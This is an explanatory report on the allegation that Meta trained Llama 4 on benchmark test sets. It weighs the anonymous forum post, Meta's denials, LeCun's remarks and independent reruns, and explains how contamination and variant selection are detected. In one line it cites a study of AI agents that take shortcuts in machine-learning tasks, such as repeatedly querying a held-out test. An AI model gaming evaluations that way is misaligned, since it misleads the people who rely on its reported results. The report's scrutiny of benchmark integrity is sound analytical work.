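# Was Llama 4 trained on benchmark test sets? The April 2025 allegation and Meta's denial

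## The Llama 4 launch and what training on a test set means

Llama 4 is a family of large language models that Meta released on 5 April 2025. Within two days, its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were in dispute. An anonymous writer on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, claimed to work in Meta's generative AI division and alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president in charge of that division, denied that Meta had trained on test sets. VentureBeat reported both statements and called the post unverified. The charge was serious because Meta had promoted the models largely through their scores, and *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) notes that developers use such scores to choose a model to build on. Doubt persisted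 a year later, when Meta unveiled its next model, Muse Spark, and Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as a dud and treated the new scores as provisional until independent experts had tested them.

### What Meta released

Meta announced three models and released two, Scout and Maverick. Scout has 109 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Maverick has 400 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, so each model uses about 17 billion parameters at a time. The third model, Behemoth, has nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs.

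Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also said that Maverick, with less than half as many active parameters, matched the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model on reasoning and coding. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* noted that, in Meta's own comparison, DeepSeek V3.1 stayed ahead on one reasoning benchmark and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Meta also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, which nobody outside the company could check. It advertised a score of 1417 on the voting site LMArena, earned by an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that the public could not download. Al-Dahle, the executive who later denied the allegation, repeated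 these claims almost word for word in his own launch statement, which the independent researcher Simon Willison reproduced.

Meta published a separate set of results for the released Maverick, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, and these are the scores that training on test sets would have inflated. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary with nearly the same title as Meta's post, reproduces them: 80.5 percent on MMLU Pro (exam questions from many subjects), 69.8 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 43.4 on LiveCodeBench.

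Outsiders can rerun those tests because Scout and Maverick are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights, or parameters, and run the models on their own machines. They can also reword a benchmark's questions or measure the probability that a model assigns to a given sentence. Meta did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot look up whether it contained a test question and have to infer this from how the model behaves. Even repeating a score takes some care, since results shift with the prompt format and the serving software, and a low result may come from a faulty set-up.

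Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Meta reported about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick, with a cutoff of August 2024. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Meta described three steps for Maverick. The first was fine-tuning on example answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favor those that score well. The Last was a light pass of training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Meta discarded more than half of the example data as too easy and concentrated on harder prompts.

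The allegation concerns post-training. It was at least technically plausible, because this stage uses selected hard questions, and a benchmark is a ready-made set of hard questions with answers. But the same is true for any developer that uses a similar training method, so it is very weak evidence against Meta in particular.

### What a test set measures

A test set is the questions and answers that a benchmark uses to score a model. The model should not have seen them in training because, as the guide for researchers *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) explains, a complex enough model can learn its training examples completely and still learn nothing that applies to new ones.

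Suppose a model can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions. Its developer trains it on the answers to 30 of the 100, chosen at random, until it gets all 30 right. It could already solve about 18 of those, so the training adds about 12 correct answers and raises the score to about 72. On 100 new questions of the same difficulty, the model would still score about 60. More generally, if a model's true success rate is *p* and it has memorised a fraction *f* of the test, it scores *p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

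The formula also shows why a score alone cannot establish whether a model memorised test answers. A published score of 72 percent could come from a model that solves 72 percent of the questions with none memorised, from the model above, or from one that has memorised half the test and solves 44 percent of the rest. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both get 92 percent in an exam, one by reasoning and one by using the answer key.

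*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in an experiment close to the invented example. Singh built 2,048 groups of small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out from the question. For each kind of task, one copy of a model trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy trained on the facts for the other half, so every task was tested with and without exposure. Without exposure, the copies could only guess, and they got about 25 percent right. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, so recall was far from perfect. The invented example's jump from 60 to 72 assumes perfect recall, so it is about the most that this much leakage could produce if nothing carried over to the other questions.

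The effect of contamination also depends on how many copies of the test set are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores hardly changed with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to the maximum at around 100. For the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up roughly 2 percent of the training text, whereas a single copy in Maverick's pre-training data would be about one part in 16 million. The comparison is loose, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Still, it suggests that a stray copy in a web crawl would raise scores much less than the same questions repeated in post-training, where the dataset is far smaller and little training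 follows to weaken the effect.

The two experiments disagree about whether rewording questions exposes memorisation, which matters for checking Llama 4. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the whole gain vanished. In Singh's experiment, almost all of the gain remained after rewording, and some remained after a deeper restructuring of the task. This is probably because Schaeffer's small models had memorised long solutions word by word, so a changed word disrupted their recall, while Singh's had memorised a short fact attached to a label that was still in the reworded question. A sharp drop on reworded questions is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a model whose score holds up may also have memorised the answers, so newly written questions are a better check.

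### Four practices and the traces they leave

Contamination is the presence of test questions in training data for any reason. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, defines it more narrowly as inadvertent inclusion in pre-training data, while Angulo and colleagues also count post-training data, regardless of intent. The charges against Meta need finer distinctions, because people have used "cheating on benchmarks" to mean at least four different things.

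**Deliberate training on test sets** means that the developer knowingly puts benchmark questions or answers into the training data. What the model memorises is stored in its weights, so an outsider who reruns the benchmark on the released weights should get roughly the published score, but a lower score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The model may also show more direct signs, such as assigning an unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test question. But both Singh and *Beyond the Black Box* note that post-training can hide these signs, so failing to find them in a finished chat model is weak evidence that they were never there.

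**Accidental contamination.** Benchmarks sit on public websites, and the crawls that supply pre-training text pick them up. The trace in the weights is of the same kind, probably fainter, and the effect on published scores is the same: they reproduce, and they overstate what the model can do on new questions. Intent leaves no mark on a parameter. What outsiders can sometimes estimate is the stage at which the questions entered. Meta also released Maverick's base version, the model before post-training, and accidental contamination from the web should already be present there, whereas questions added in post-training would affect only the chat version. (Post-training also raises scores legitimately, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

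Dates help in a similar way. Meta reported LiveCodeBench results on problems from October 2024 to February 2025, after the August 2024 cutoff, so those problems cannot have been in the pre-training data if the cutoff is accurate. But the cutoff does not cover post-training, and a good result on the later problems would not disprove the anonymous writer's charge. Showing that somebody acted on purpose requires documents or witnesses.

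**Tuning a model to what a benchmark rewards.** A developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test questions, or on the style graders prefer, without training on the questions themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* for LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble LMArena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

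In such a case, the model has learned a real but narrow skill rather than memorized the test answers. New questions in the familiar format will not expose this, because the model does well on those too. The published scores can be reproduced, but they are high on the targeted benchmark and ordinary on other tests of the same ability. Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers in the questions, or adding irrelevant clauses, to see whether the score holds. It is hard to say where this practice becomes improper, because teaching a model mathematics overlaps a good deal with teaching it to do well on mathematics tests, and a developer sincerely attempting the first can also do some of the second.

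In **variant selection**, the developer tests several versions of a model and reports the best result, or uses different versions for different benchmarks. Neither practice requires training on test data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out test as a separate way that test information leaks.

The bias arises because every measured score is the model's true level plus some luck, so picking the highest of several scores tends to select for good luck as well as quality. Even if all *N* versions are equally good, the highest of their *N* scores will on average be higher than the score of any one version. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well inside the margin of error of about 20 points on each, but four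 other models ranked between them. The team also counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4.

Any evidence of selection is in the scores, because selection leaves nothing in the released weights that an outsider could identify. If the developer releases the winning version, a new measurement will tend to be somewhat lower. If it releases a different version, outsiders may not be able to reproduce the published score at all. After test-set training, by contrast, a rerun should reproduce the score, because the released weights contain the memorised answers. A gap between Meta's published score and an outsider's rerun therefore points towards selection or a faulty set-up, while a gap between the same released model's scores on old and new questions points towards contamination.

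### Timeline

- 5 April 2025: Meta releases Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.
- About 6 April 2025: the anonymous allegation appears on 1point3acres; the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* has Llama 4 coming out "yesterday".
- 7 April 2025: Al-Dahle denies the charge on X, on the Monday after the release according to a TechCrunch report that Birchtree quotes.
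- 7 April 2025: LMArena criticises Meta for not making clear that it had submitted a customised model, as The Verge reported.
- 11 April 2025: a user on X points out the released Maverick in 32nd place on LMArena, in a post that Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces.
- Late April 2025: Singh and colleagues publish *The Leaderboard Illusion*.
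- 2 January 2026: the Financial Times publishes an interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, in which Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, says that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

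## What insiders and Meta said

The charge that Meta trained on test sets comes from one post on 1point3acres by an author who is still anonymous. An English translation soon appeared on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines, and then on X. On Monday 7 April the AI scholar and critic Gary Marcus discussed it in his newsletter. VentureBeat reported that Reddit users doubted the post was genuine, and according to JikGuard's *Meta's Llama 4 'herd' controversy and AI contamination, explained* (2025), nobody had offered evidence that it was.

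### What the post claimed

The wording of the post's five claims matters, and at least two English translations are circulating. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* copies the one from Reddit, and Neowin published another.

| Claim | Translation from Reddit (FastML) | Translation in Neowin |
|---|---|---|
| Internal results | The model was still far behind the best open-source models | The same |
| Test sets | Leaders "suggested blending" them into post-training for a "presentable" result | Leaders "suggested mixing" them in for a result that "looks okay" |
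| End-of-April deadline | Missing the target would have "dire consequences" | Missing it might "stop further investment" |
| Author's resignation | The author has resigned and wants no credit in the Llama 4 technical report | The same |
| Vice-president's resignation | Meta's "VP of AI" resigned "for similar reasons" | The author has "heard" that the VP resigned "for the same reason" |

In both translations, the company's leaders *suggested* putting test sets into post-training. The author does not say who suggested it, which benchmarks they meant or whether anyone acted on it. The resignation implies that the author took the suggestion seriously. In Neowin's translation, the author also objects to "this practice", which sounds like something already under way, but the Reddit version says "this approach". Even so, all of this could be true of a company that considered training on test sets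 and then decided against it.

Some press accounts lost the distinction. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported the allegation that the leaders had *mixed* the test sets in. Beebom also wrote that the author had linked the affair to the resignation of Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research. Neither translation names Pineau.

### How the claims hold up

The claim of weak internal results is the easiest to believe. Marcus, in *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, cites media reports that Meta delayed Llama 4 partly because it fell short of expectations. In *Meta genai org in panic mode*, sseen copied a second anonymous post, apparently written by an employee before the launch, who complained that DeepSeek V3 had already outperformed Llama 4 on benchmarks. That post is also unverified. A disappointing model gives a team a motive to cheat, but it doesn't show that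 the team did.

The deadline is harder to judge. Meta released the models more than three weeks before the end of the month, which fits awkwardly with a team struggling to reach its targets by late April, unless it had already reached them, by whatever means. The early release does not refute the author, since a team can finish early, and Meta had scheduled LlamaCon, its new AI conference, for 29 April, which would have made a natural internal deadline. But the conference date was public, so an outsider could have guessed at such a deadline.

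Nobody outside Meta can check whether the author resigned, because the author is anonymous. Outsiders also can't tell whether a name is missing from a list of contributors because the person asked to have it removed or because it never belonged there.

Many readers thought Pineau's departure confirmed the post's claim about a vice president. The Associated Press reported in *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) that Pineau, the vice president for AI research, announced on 1 April that she would leave at the end of May after eight years at the company. Her title is close to the one in the post. However, she ran FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, while a separate generative AI organisation, GenAI, built Llama 4 under Al-Dahle. According to Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, Pineau and FAIR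 developed the original Llama and Llama 2. A GenAI team under another vice president, Manohar Paluri, then took over the work, and FAIR was mostly left out.

FAIR and GenAI were not completely separate. Meta had put them into a single group in January 2024 and told Goldman that they worked closely together, so Pineau could well have heard about a problem with Llama 4. She gave no hint of one in her public statements. She told Goldman that she remained very enthusiastic about Meta's AI work and that the time was "simply right for me personally" to move on. On LinkedIn she expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers. Departing executives rarely criticise their employers in public, so these remarks are weak evidence that she had no complaint. But VentureBeat pointed out that Pineau also promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend, which is hard to reconcile with resigning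 in protest at how her colleagues had trained it.

The timing also weakens the match, because news of Pineau's departure was out several days before the anonymous author wrote. Anyone inventing the post could have included it, along with the poor early reviews that the author mentions. Outsiders have been able to confirm only details that were already public by then, not the part that only an insider could have known.

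Marcus nevertheless found the rumour "pretty plausible", though he said he could not vouch for it. He thought the model's poor reception and Pineau's exit both corroborated it. He had known Pineau for years as someone who cared about the integrity of machine-learning research, and he cited the AI Replicability Checklist she produced at McGill University before joining Meta. He argued that what the post described would absolutely violate her values. That is a reasonable guess about how Pineau would have reacted if she had known of such a thing, but it is not evidence that she knew of it or that it happened. Meta's promotion of a leaderboard score from a version of Maverick that it did not release is a better reason to take the post seriously, because a team willing to do that is somewhat more likely to have discussed something worse.

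Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was scathing about the release but assumed that this accusation was probably false. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, quotes him as placing Meta among the labs whose statements about their models "are not to be trusted". Still, Mowshowitz did not think Meta would go so far, or that it needed to, because a developer training on more than 22 trillion tokens has to work hard to keep benchmark questions out. His second reason is weaker than it looks. If the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained are any guide, a few stray copies in a web crawl raise a score only slightly, so a team desperate for better numbers would still have had something to gain from adding the questions on purpose.

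On balance, the post is weak evidence that somebody at Meta suggested training on test sets, and weaker evidence that anybody did it.

### Meta's denial

Al-Dahle's statement of 7 April, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, dealt mostly with complaints about quality. He wrote that Meta was glad to get Llama 4 into people's hands and was already hearing of great results, but also of "mixed quality across different services". Because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, he expected the public implementations, the software that various companies use to serve the models, to take several days to get "dialed in". He said Meta would keep fixing bugs and bringing partners on board.

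He then denied the claims that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do ..." His "best understanding" was that the uneven quality came from implementations that still needed stabilising. He closed by calling the models a significant advancement.

Outsiders can test the explanation about implementations by rerunning the released models, but they cannot verify the denial itself. It deserves some weight because Al-Dahle ran the organisation that built Llama 4 and, under his own name, unequivocally denied deliberate training on test sets. He also had an obvious interest in denying the charge whether or not it was true.

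Taken literally, Al-Dahle's denial does not contradict the anonymous author, who reported a suggestion to train on test sets, while Al-Dahle denied that Meta had done so. If a manager proposed adding test sets and the engineers refused, both told the truth, though "we would never do that" would not accurately describe the manager.

Al-Dahle also did not address accidental contamination. "We would never do that" denies deliberate training on test sets, and it could be honest even if Meta's web data contained some benchmark questions that nobody had noticed. He wrote nothing about variant selection, although by that Monday critics were already objecting that the Maverick on LMArena was not the released one.

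Al-Dahle could have supported the denial by describing how Meta kept benchmark questions out of its training data. Readers who replied to him asked for more technical documentation of this general kind. Public information is still scarce. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades AI developers on what they disclose, and its *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta zero for Llama 4's data-processing methods because Meta had provided no information. CRFM's sample answer that would earn the point includes removing the overlap between training and test data. One technique it lists is searching for "canary strings", distinctive markers that benchmark authors place in their files so that developers can find and delete those files. Meta also scored zero on outside access because it named no independent party that could inspect the data directly. Meta may well have filtered its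 data carefully, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

A second denial, from someone closer to the work, would be stronger evidence if it were better sourced. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* reports that Licheng Yu, a research scientist manager at Meta, replied in the comments under his own name. Yu reportedly said that the team was listening to complaints and hoped to improve the next version. He also denied that it had overfitted to test sets, which means fitting a model so closely to the test questions that its scores don't carry over to new ones. DataFunTalk describes Yu as the leader of reinforcement learning on text and images for Scout and Maverick. That work is part of post-training, the stage at issue, so Yu was probably well placed to notice benchmark questions in at least some of the data.

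The article is unreliable, though. It is a repost from the Chinese outlet APPSO, and it says Llama 4 has 20 trillion parameters, ten times as many as even the unreleased Behemoth. It describes mixing test sets into post-training as a way to help the model generalise, which is nearly the opposite of the accusation. Its summary says Al-Dahle acknowledged internal concerns that led staff to resign, but his statement contains no such acknowledgement. Yu's denial may be genuine, but this account of it adds only a little to Al-Dahle's denial.

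Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more forthcoming about variant selection in remarks that Willison (2025) posted on 1 May. He said that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of LMArena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He offered this as an example of how "easily gameable" many benchmarks are, not as a confession. The tuning he described targeted a ranking based on users' votes, which has no fixed answer key to train on.

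### Yann LeCun's interview

Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta after more than a decade, was the most prominent insider to criticise the benchmark results. His criticism came in an interview by Melissa Heikkilä, which the Financial Times published on 2 January 2026, according to Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. LeCun told her that the "results were fudged a little bit" and, as quoted by Slashdot, that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results."

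This describes variant selection, which doesn't require test questions in the training data. Even if each model earns its score fairly, the combined results mislead, because a customer who downloads one model won't get all of those scores. "Fudged" could cover other things, but the only method LeCun named was using different models. He doesn't mention training on test sets in any of his quoted remarks.

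It is also unclear how much LeCun knew at first hand. He helped found FAIR, directed it until 2018 and stayed on as Meta's chief AI scientist. He temporarily ran the lab again when Pineau resigned, but he did not lead the Llama 4 team. According to Blockchain News's summary of his post on X from 27 November 2025, LeCun said that he had not worked directly on any Llama model and that GenAI had built Llama 2, 3 and 4. (Goldman credits FAIR with Llama 2, but the two accounts agree about Llama 4.) He may therefore have learned about the benchmarking from colleagues, or even from the news, since the use of a different model on LMArena became public within days of the launch. But a chief scientist hears things that outsiders do not, and LeCun spoke of "benchmarks" in the plural, which goes beyond the LMArena case.

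LeCun also had reasons to be harsh. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he found staying at Meta "politically difficult", considered large language models a dead end and called Alexandr Wang, the much younger executive Meta had placed above him, inexperienced. He was also starting a company built on a rival approach. His remark could still be true, and it matches what Zuckerberg had already conceded about LMArena. Neither The Decoder's nor Slashdot's account of the interview includes a reply from Meta or the Llama 4 team.

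LeCun was probably better placed to observe Zuckerberg's reaction. "Mark was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved," he said, adding that Zuckerberg had sidelined the whole GenAI organisation, that many people had left and that more would. Meta's next moves fit this account. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder Wang chief AI officer, in charge of a new unit. But a chief executive might do all this over a model that disappointed customers, even if every published score had been sound, so the reorganisation is poor evidence about which kind of misconduct, if any, upset him.

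If training on test sets had been common knowledge inside Meta, an outspoken scientist who was leaving the company might also have mentioned it. He apparently did not, but this is only weak evidence in Meta's favour because he was not on the team.

Later retellings made the interview sound broader than it was. Slashdot's headline had LeCun confirming "Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation", and its summary recalled earlier accusations that Meta had gamed benchmarks. A reader who remembered the anonymous post could easily conclude that LeCun had confirmed it. Williams wrote that Meta had fine-tuned specific models for prominent benchmarks and then released different ones, but LeCun's quoted words do not mention fine-tuning. Kahn wrote that the company "later admitted" to boosting its scores with specialised, unreleased versions, without saying who made the admission. Zuckerberg's comments would fit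 that description for LMArena, but not for other benchmarks. Neither Williams nor Kahn says that anyone at Meta admitted to training on test sets.

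## What tests of the released models show

Anyone can download the released Maverick, so outsiders have checked some of Meta's scores. The closest comparison is on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Meta's figure roughly holds up. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page where the research group Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks, lists 67 percent, compared with Meta's 69.8. The table also includes two rival models from the same spring with nearly the same overall rating from Epoch.

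| Benchmark (percent, except the rating) | Maverick, according to Meta | Maverick, according to Epoch AI | OpenAI model of 14 April 2025 | Mistral model of 7 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | – | 132 | 134 | 133 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.8 | 67 | 66 | 60 |
| MATH, Level 5 (hardest problems) | – | 73 | 87 | 82 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | – | 16 | 32 | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | – | 4 | 4 | – |
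| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | – | 0 | 0 | – |

Only the scores in the GPQA Diamond row are directly comparable. Meta also published a MATH score of 61.2, but that was for the base version on the whole benchmark.

### Do Meta's scores reproduce?

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap between 69.8 and 67 percent is five or six answers. A model's score varies that much from run to run. The numerical precision of the weights can also affect the score. Meta tested its models at 16-bit precision but also distributed a compressed 8-bit version of Maverick.

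Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines seven tests in its Intelligence Index. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Maverick had 49 points on the index by 7 April, two days after the release. That put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just behind GPT-4o at 50 and further behind DeepSeek V3 at 53. Scout had 36.

Two days later, Artificial Analysis revised those figures. On the multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, it began to accept answers written as "The best answer is A". Scout's score rose seven points to 43, and Maverick's rose to 50. Scout's first score was too low because of how the tester read its answers, which is a good reason to distrust any single poor result from the first week.

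The GPQA result is evidence against Meta having used a stronger unreleased model for that test, because the released Maverick should then have fallen well short of Meta's score. LeCun's remark that the team used different models for different benchmarks may be true of other tests, but probably not of GPQA Diamond, unless the models happened to be equally good at science.

A successful rerun cannot rule out contamination, though, because memorised answers come with the weights.

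### Why did Maverick do worse on other benchmarks?

Meta's tables left out several benchmarks on which Maverick did badly. Maverick solved 16 percent of the 225 programming exercises in Aider Polyglot, which cover six languages and require the model to edit code until it passes a set of tests. It solved 4 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and none in ARC-AGI-2.

Llama 4 also did poorly on long texts, although Meta advertised that Maverick could take in a million tokens at once and Scout ten million. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow a long narrative, including how events change over time and what each character knows. The Decoder reported that with stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1 percent right and Scout 15.6 percent, against 90.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick did no better than Meta's older Llama 3.3.

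Maverick did better on LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions so that models cannot have seen them all in training. It scored about 54, close behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models Meta said Maverick beat. That is a respectable score, and a model whose ability came mostly from leaked answers should have done worse.

Contamination would explain why a model does well on benchmarks its developer reports and badly on others, but a gap between science questions and code editing is weak evidence of it because these are different skills. Comparing Maverick with its rivals helps a little. The OpenAI model in the table also got 4 and 0 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so Maverick's scores there were normal for its class. But Maverick did half as well as the OpenAI model on Aider, and it trailed both rivals on MATH while beating them on GPQA Diamond.

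That pattern fits an inflated GPQA score, but it fits equally well a model that knows a lot of science and is mediocre at mathematics and code. Accidental contamination would usually produce the opposite pattern. MATH is older than GPQA and its problems are widely copied online, so a web crawl should have helped Maverick more on MATH. If Meta deliberately trained on the MATH test set, the training had little effect, because a model that had thoroughly memorised the answers would score far above 73 percent.

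A developer can make a model look better through a **favourable choice of benchmarks**, without any leaked questions. Park and Shih (2025), in *Llama 4 Looked Great on the Leaderboard*, write that developers are tempted to highlight the benchmarks on which their models excel, and that some of those high scores will be luck. Park and Shih work for an investment firm, and their argument applies to every developer, but Meta's long-context results may be an example. Meta reported how well the models translated to and from a little-known language after being given a book about it. Its tables included no test of following a long story, a skill on which Fiction.live found Maverick far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

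Al-Dahle blamed faulty implementations. If he was right, scores should have risen as the companies serving the models fixed their software. The cleanest check is to run the same benchmark on the same service before and after a fix. Artificial Analysis's correction doesn't test this, because the company changed how it read the answers, not how anyone ran the models.

Maverick, however, already had 49 of its eventual 50 points in Artificial Analysis's first result, two days after the release, so whatever services Artificial Analysis used were running it well enough for those seven tests. A bug could still have hurt Maverick elsewhere, most plausibly on long texts. Scout has an unusual design for long texts. Some of its layers receive no information about word order, and the software has to rescale the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part of the text) while the model is running.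 A service that got this wrong might answer short questions well and still fail to follow the plot of a novel. Al-Dahle's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven for the poor results on long texts, and less convincing for those on short programming exercises.

The simplest explanation is that Maverick was weaker at those tasks. It uses 17 billion parameters at a time, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek V3, and Epoch AI gives the two models the same overall rating. At its release, Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking, which makes it a decent model, though not as strong as Meta described. Weakness at those tasks and a flattering choice of benchmarks could account for most of the gap, so the gap is little evidence that Maverick was trained on test sets.

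### Tests with altered questions

A more direct check is to change a benchmark's questions and see how far the score falls. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. The simple version changes details but can be solved the same way, while the hard version makes a small change so that the original method no longer works.

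Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the two roots of a quadratic equation, which can be calculated from the coefficients without solving the equation. Changing the coefficients would be a simple alteration, because it changes the answer but not the method. Asking for the sum of only the positive roots would be a hard one, because this shortcut no longer works.

The tester runs the model on the originals and on both altered sets, then compares the scores. A large drop on the simple set is the clearer warning, since a model that understands the method should score almost as well after the change. A drop on the hard set is ambiguous. The model may be applying a learned method without checking whether it still fits, which Huang and colleagues regard as a form of memorisation, or it may score lower because the problems are harder. Strong models also score lower on the hard set. OpenAI's o1-mini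 fell by about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. A drop for Llama 4 would therefore be suspicious only if it were clearly larger than the drop for comparable models. With 279 problems, chance alone can move each score by about five points.

Park and Shih reported on 15 April 2025 that Llama 4 showed a "somewhat unusually sharp performance drop" on this benchmark. This is the most direct published hint of memorisation in the released models, but they gave no figures and did not specify which Llama 4 model they meant or whether the drop was on the simple or the hard problems. They also thought it premature to conclude that Meta had trained on benchmark answers, given Al-Dahle's denial.

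Mowshowitz doubted the anonymous post but thought that one chart of Llama 4's results, which may have shown these same MATH-Perturb scores, looked like cheating. He added that Meta could have caused this without intending to, by filtering its web data carelessly or by repeatedly adjusting the model until its test scores improved.

Scout has since done reasonably well on another set of altered problems. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested several models on school mathematics problems in Bangla, each altered in one of several ways. Scout got 87.43 percent on problems with new wording. Meta reported 90.6 percent for Scout on MGSM, which contains translated school problems in their original form. The two tests use different problems and languages, so the three-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of rewording, but there is no sign of a large drop. Scout may still have memorised some answers,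 because a good score on reworded problems doesn't rule that out. In Singh's experiment with invented facts, almost all of the benefit of exposure remained after rewording.

Altered questions can also produce false alarms. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, the older test on which MMLU Pro is based, and tested six models on both versions. Llama 3.3, the predecessor of Llama 4, fell from 77.1 to 63.5 percent. GPT-4o rose by almost nine points, perhaps because its own phrasing was easier for it to answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 percent on the original questions, which is far too low for such a capable model. A marking fault like the one that lowered Scout's score by seven points is a likelier cause than lack of knowledge. These problems make the drop doubtful evidence of contamination even in Llama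 3.3.

### Tests with truncated questions

In a partial-prompt test, the tester gives a model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. They gave the model the first 40, 60 or 80 percent of each problem, had it continue the text by always choosing the most probable next token, and compared its continuation with the missing words.

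One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The researchers cut the question off just before the words "it true that". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question, about divisors.

A mathematical version of the Qwen model was evidently trained on much of MATH-500. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in that benchmark, it completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 percent without being shown the rest of the question. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 percent and correctly answered 2.4 percent. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a collection of problems newer than both models.

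The result for Llama 3.1 8B is mildly reassuring about Meta's earlier training data, but it doesn't apply to Maverick. Maverick is a later model trained on different data, and it has 50 times as many parameters, so it can probably memorise more.

Later work has found that the test can mislead in both directions. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), by Abhishek Anand, who works at Meta, examined the test using seven models, none of them a Llama. Problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, served as a control because most of the models could not have seen them. When the models received 80 percent of a problem, they completed 8.6 percent of these problems exactly, because AIME problems often end with a short request that a model can guess, such as "Find m+n". With 60 percent or less of the text, there were no false alarms of this kind.

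The test may also miss contamination, and that error matters more for Llama 4. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had built by further training the heavily contaminated Qwen model. Given 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed only 2.6 percent of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6 percent for the Qwen model. It may have lost the ability to recite the leaked problems while still benefiting from them. Anand says the result is consistent with missed contamination but doesn't prove it. Maverick's chat version also went through several rounds of post-training, so the test could miss contamination there too.

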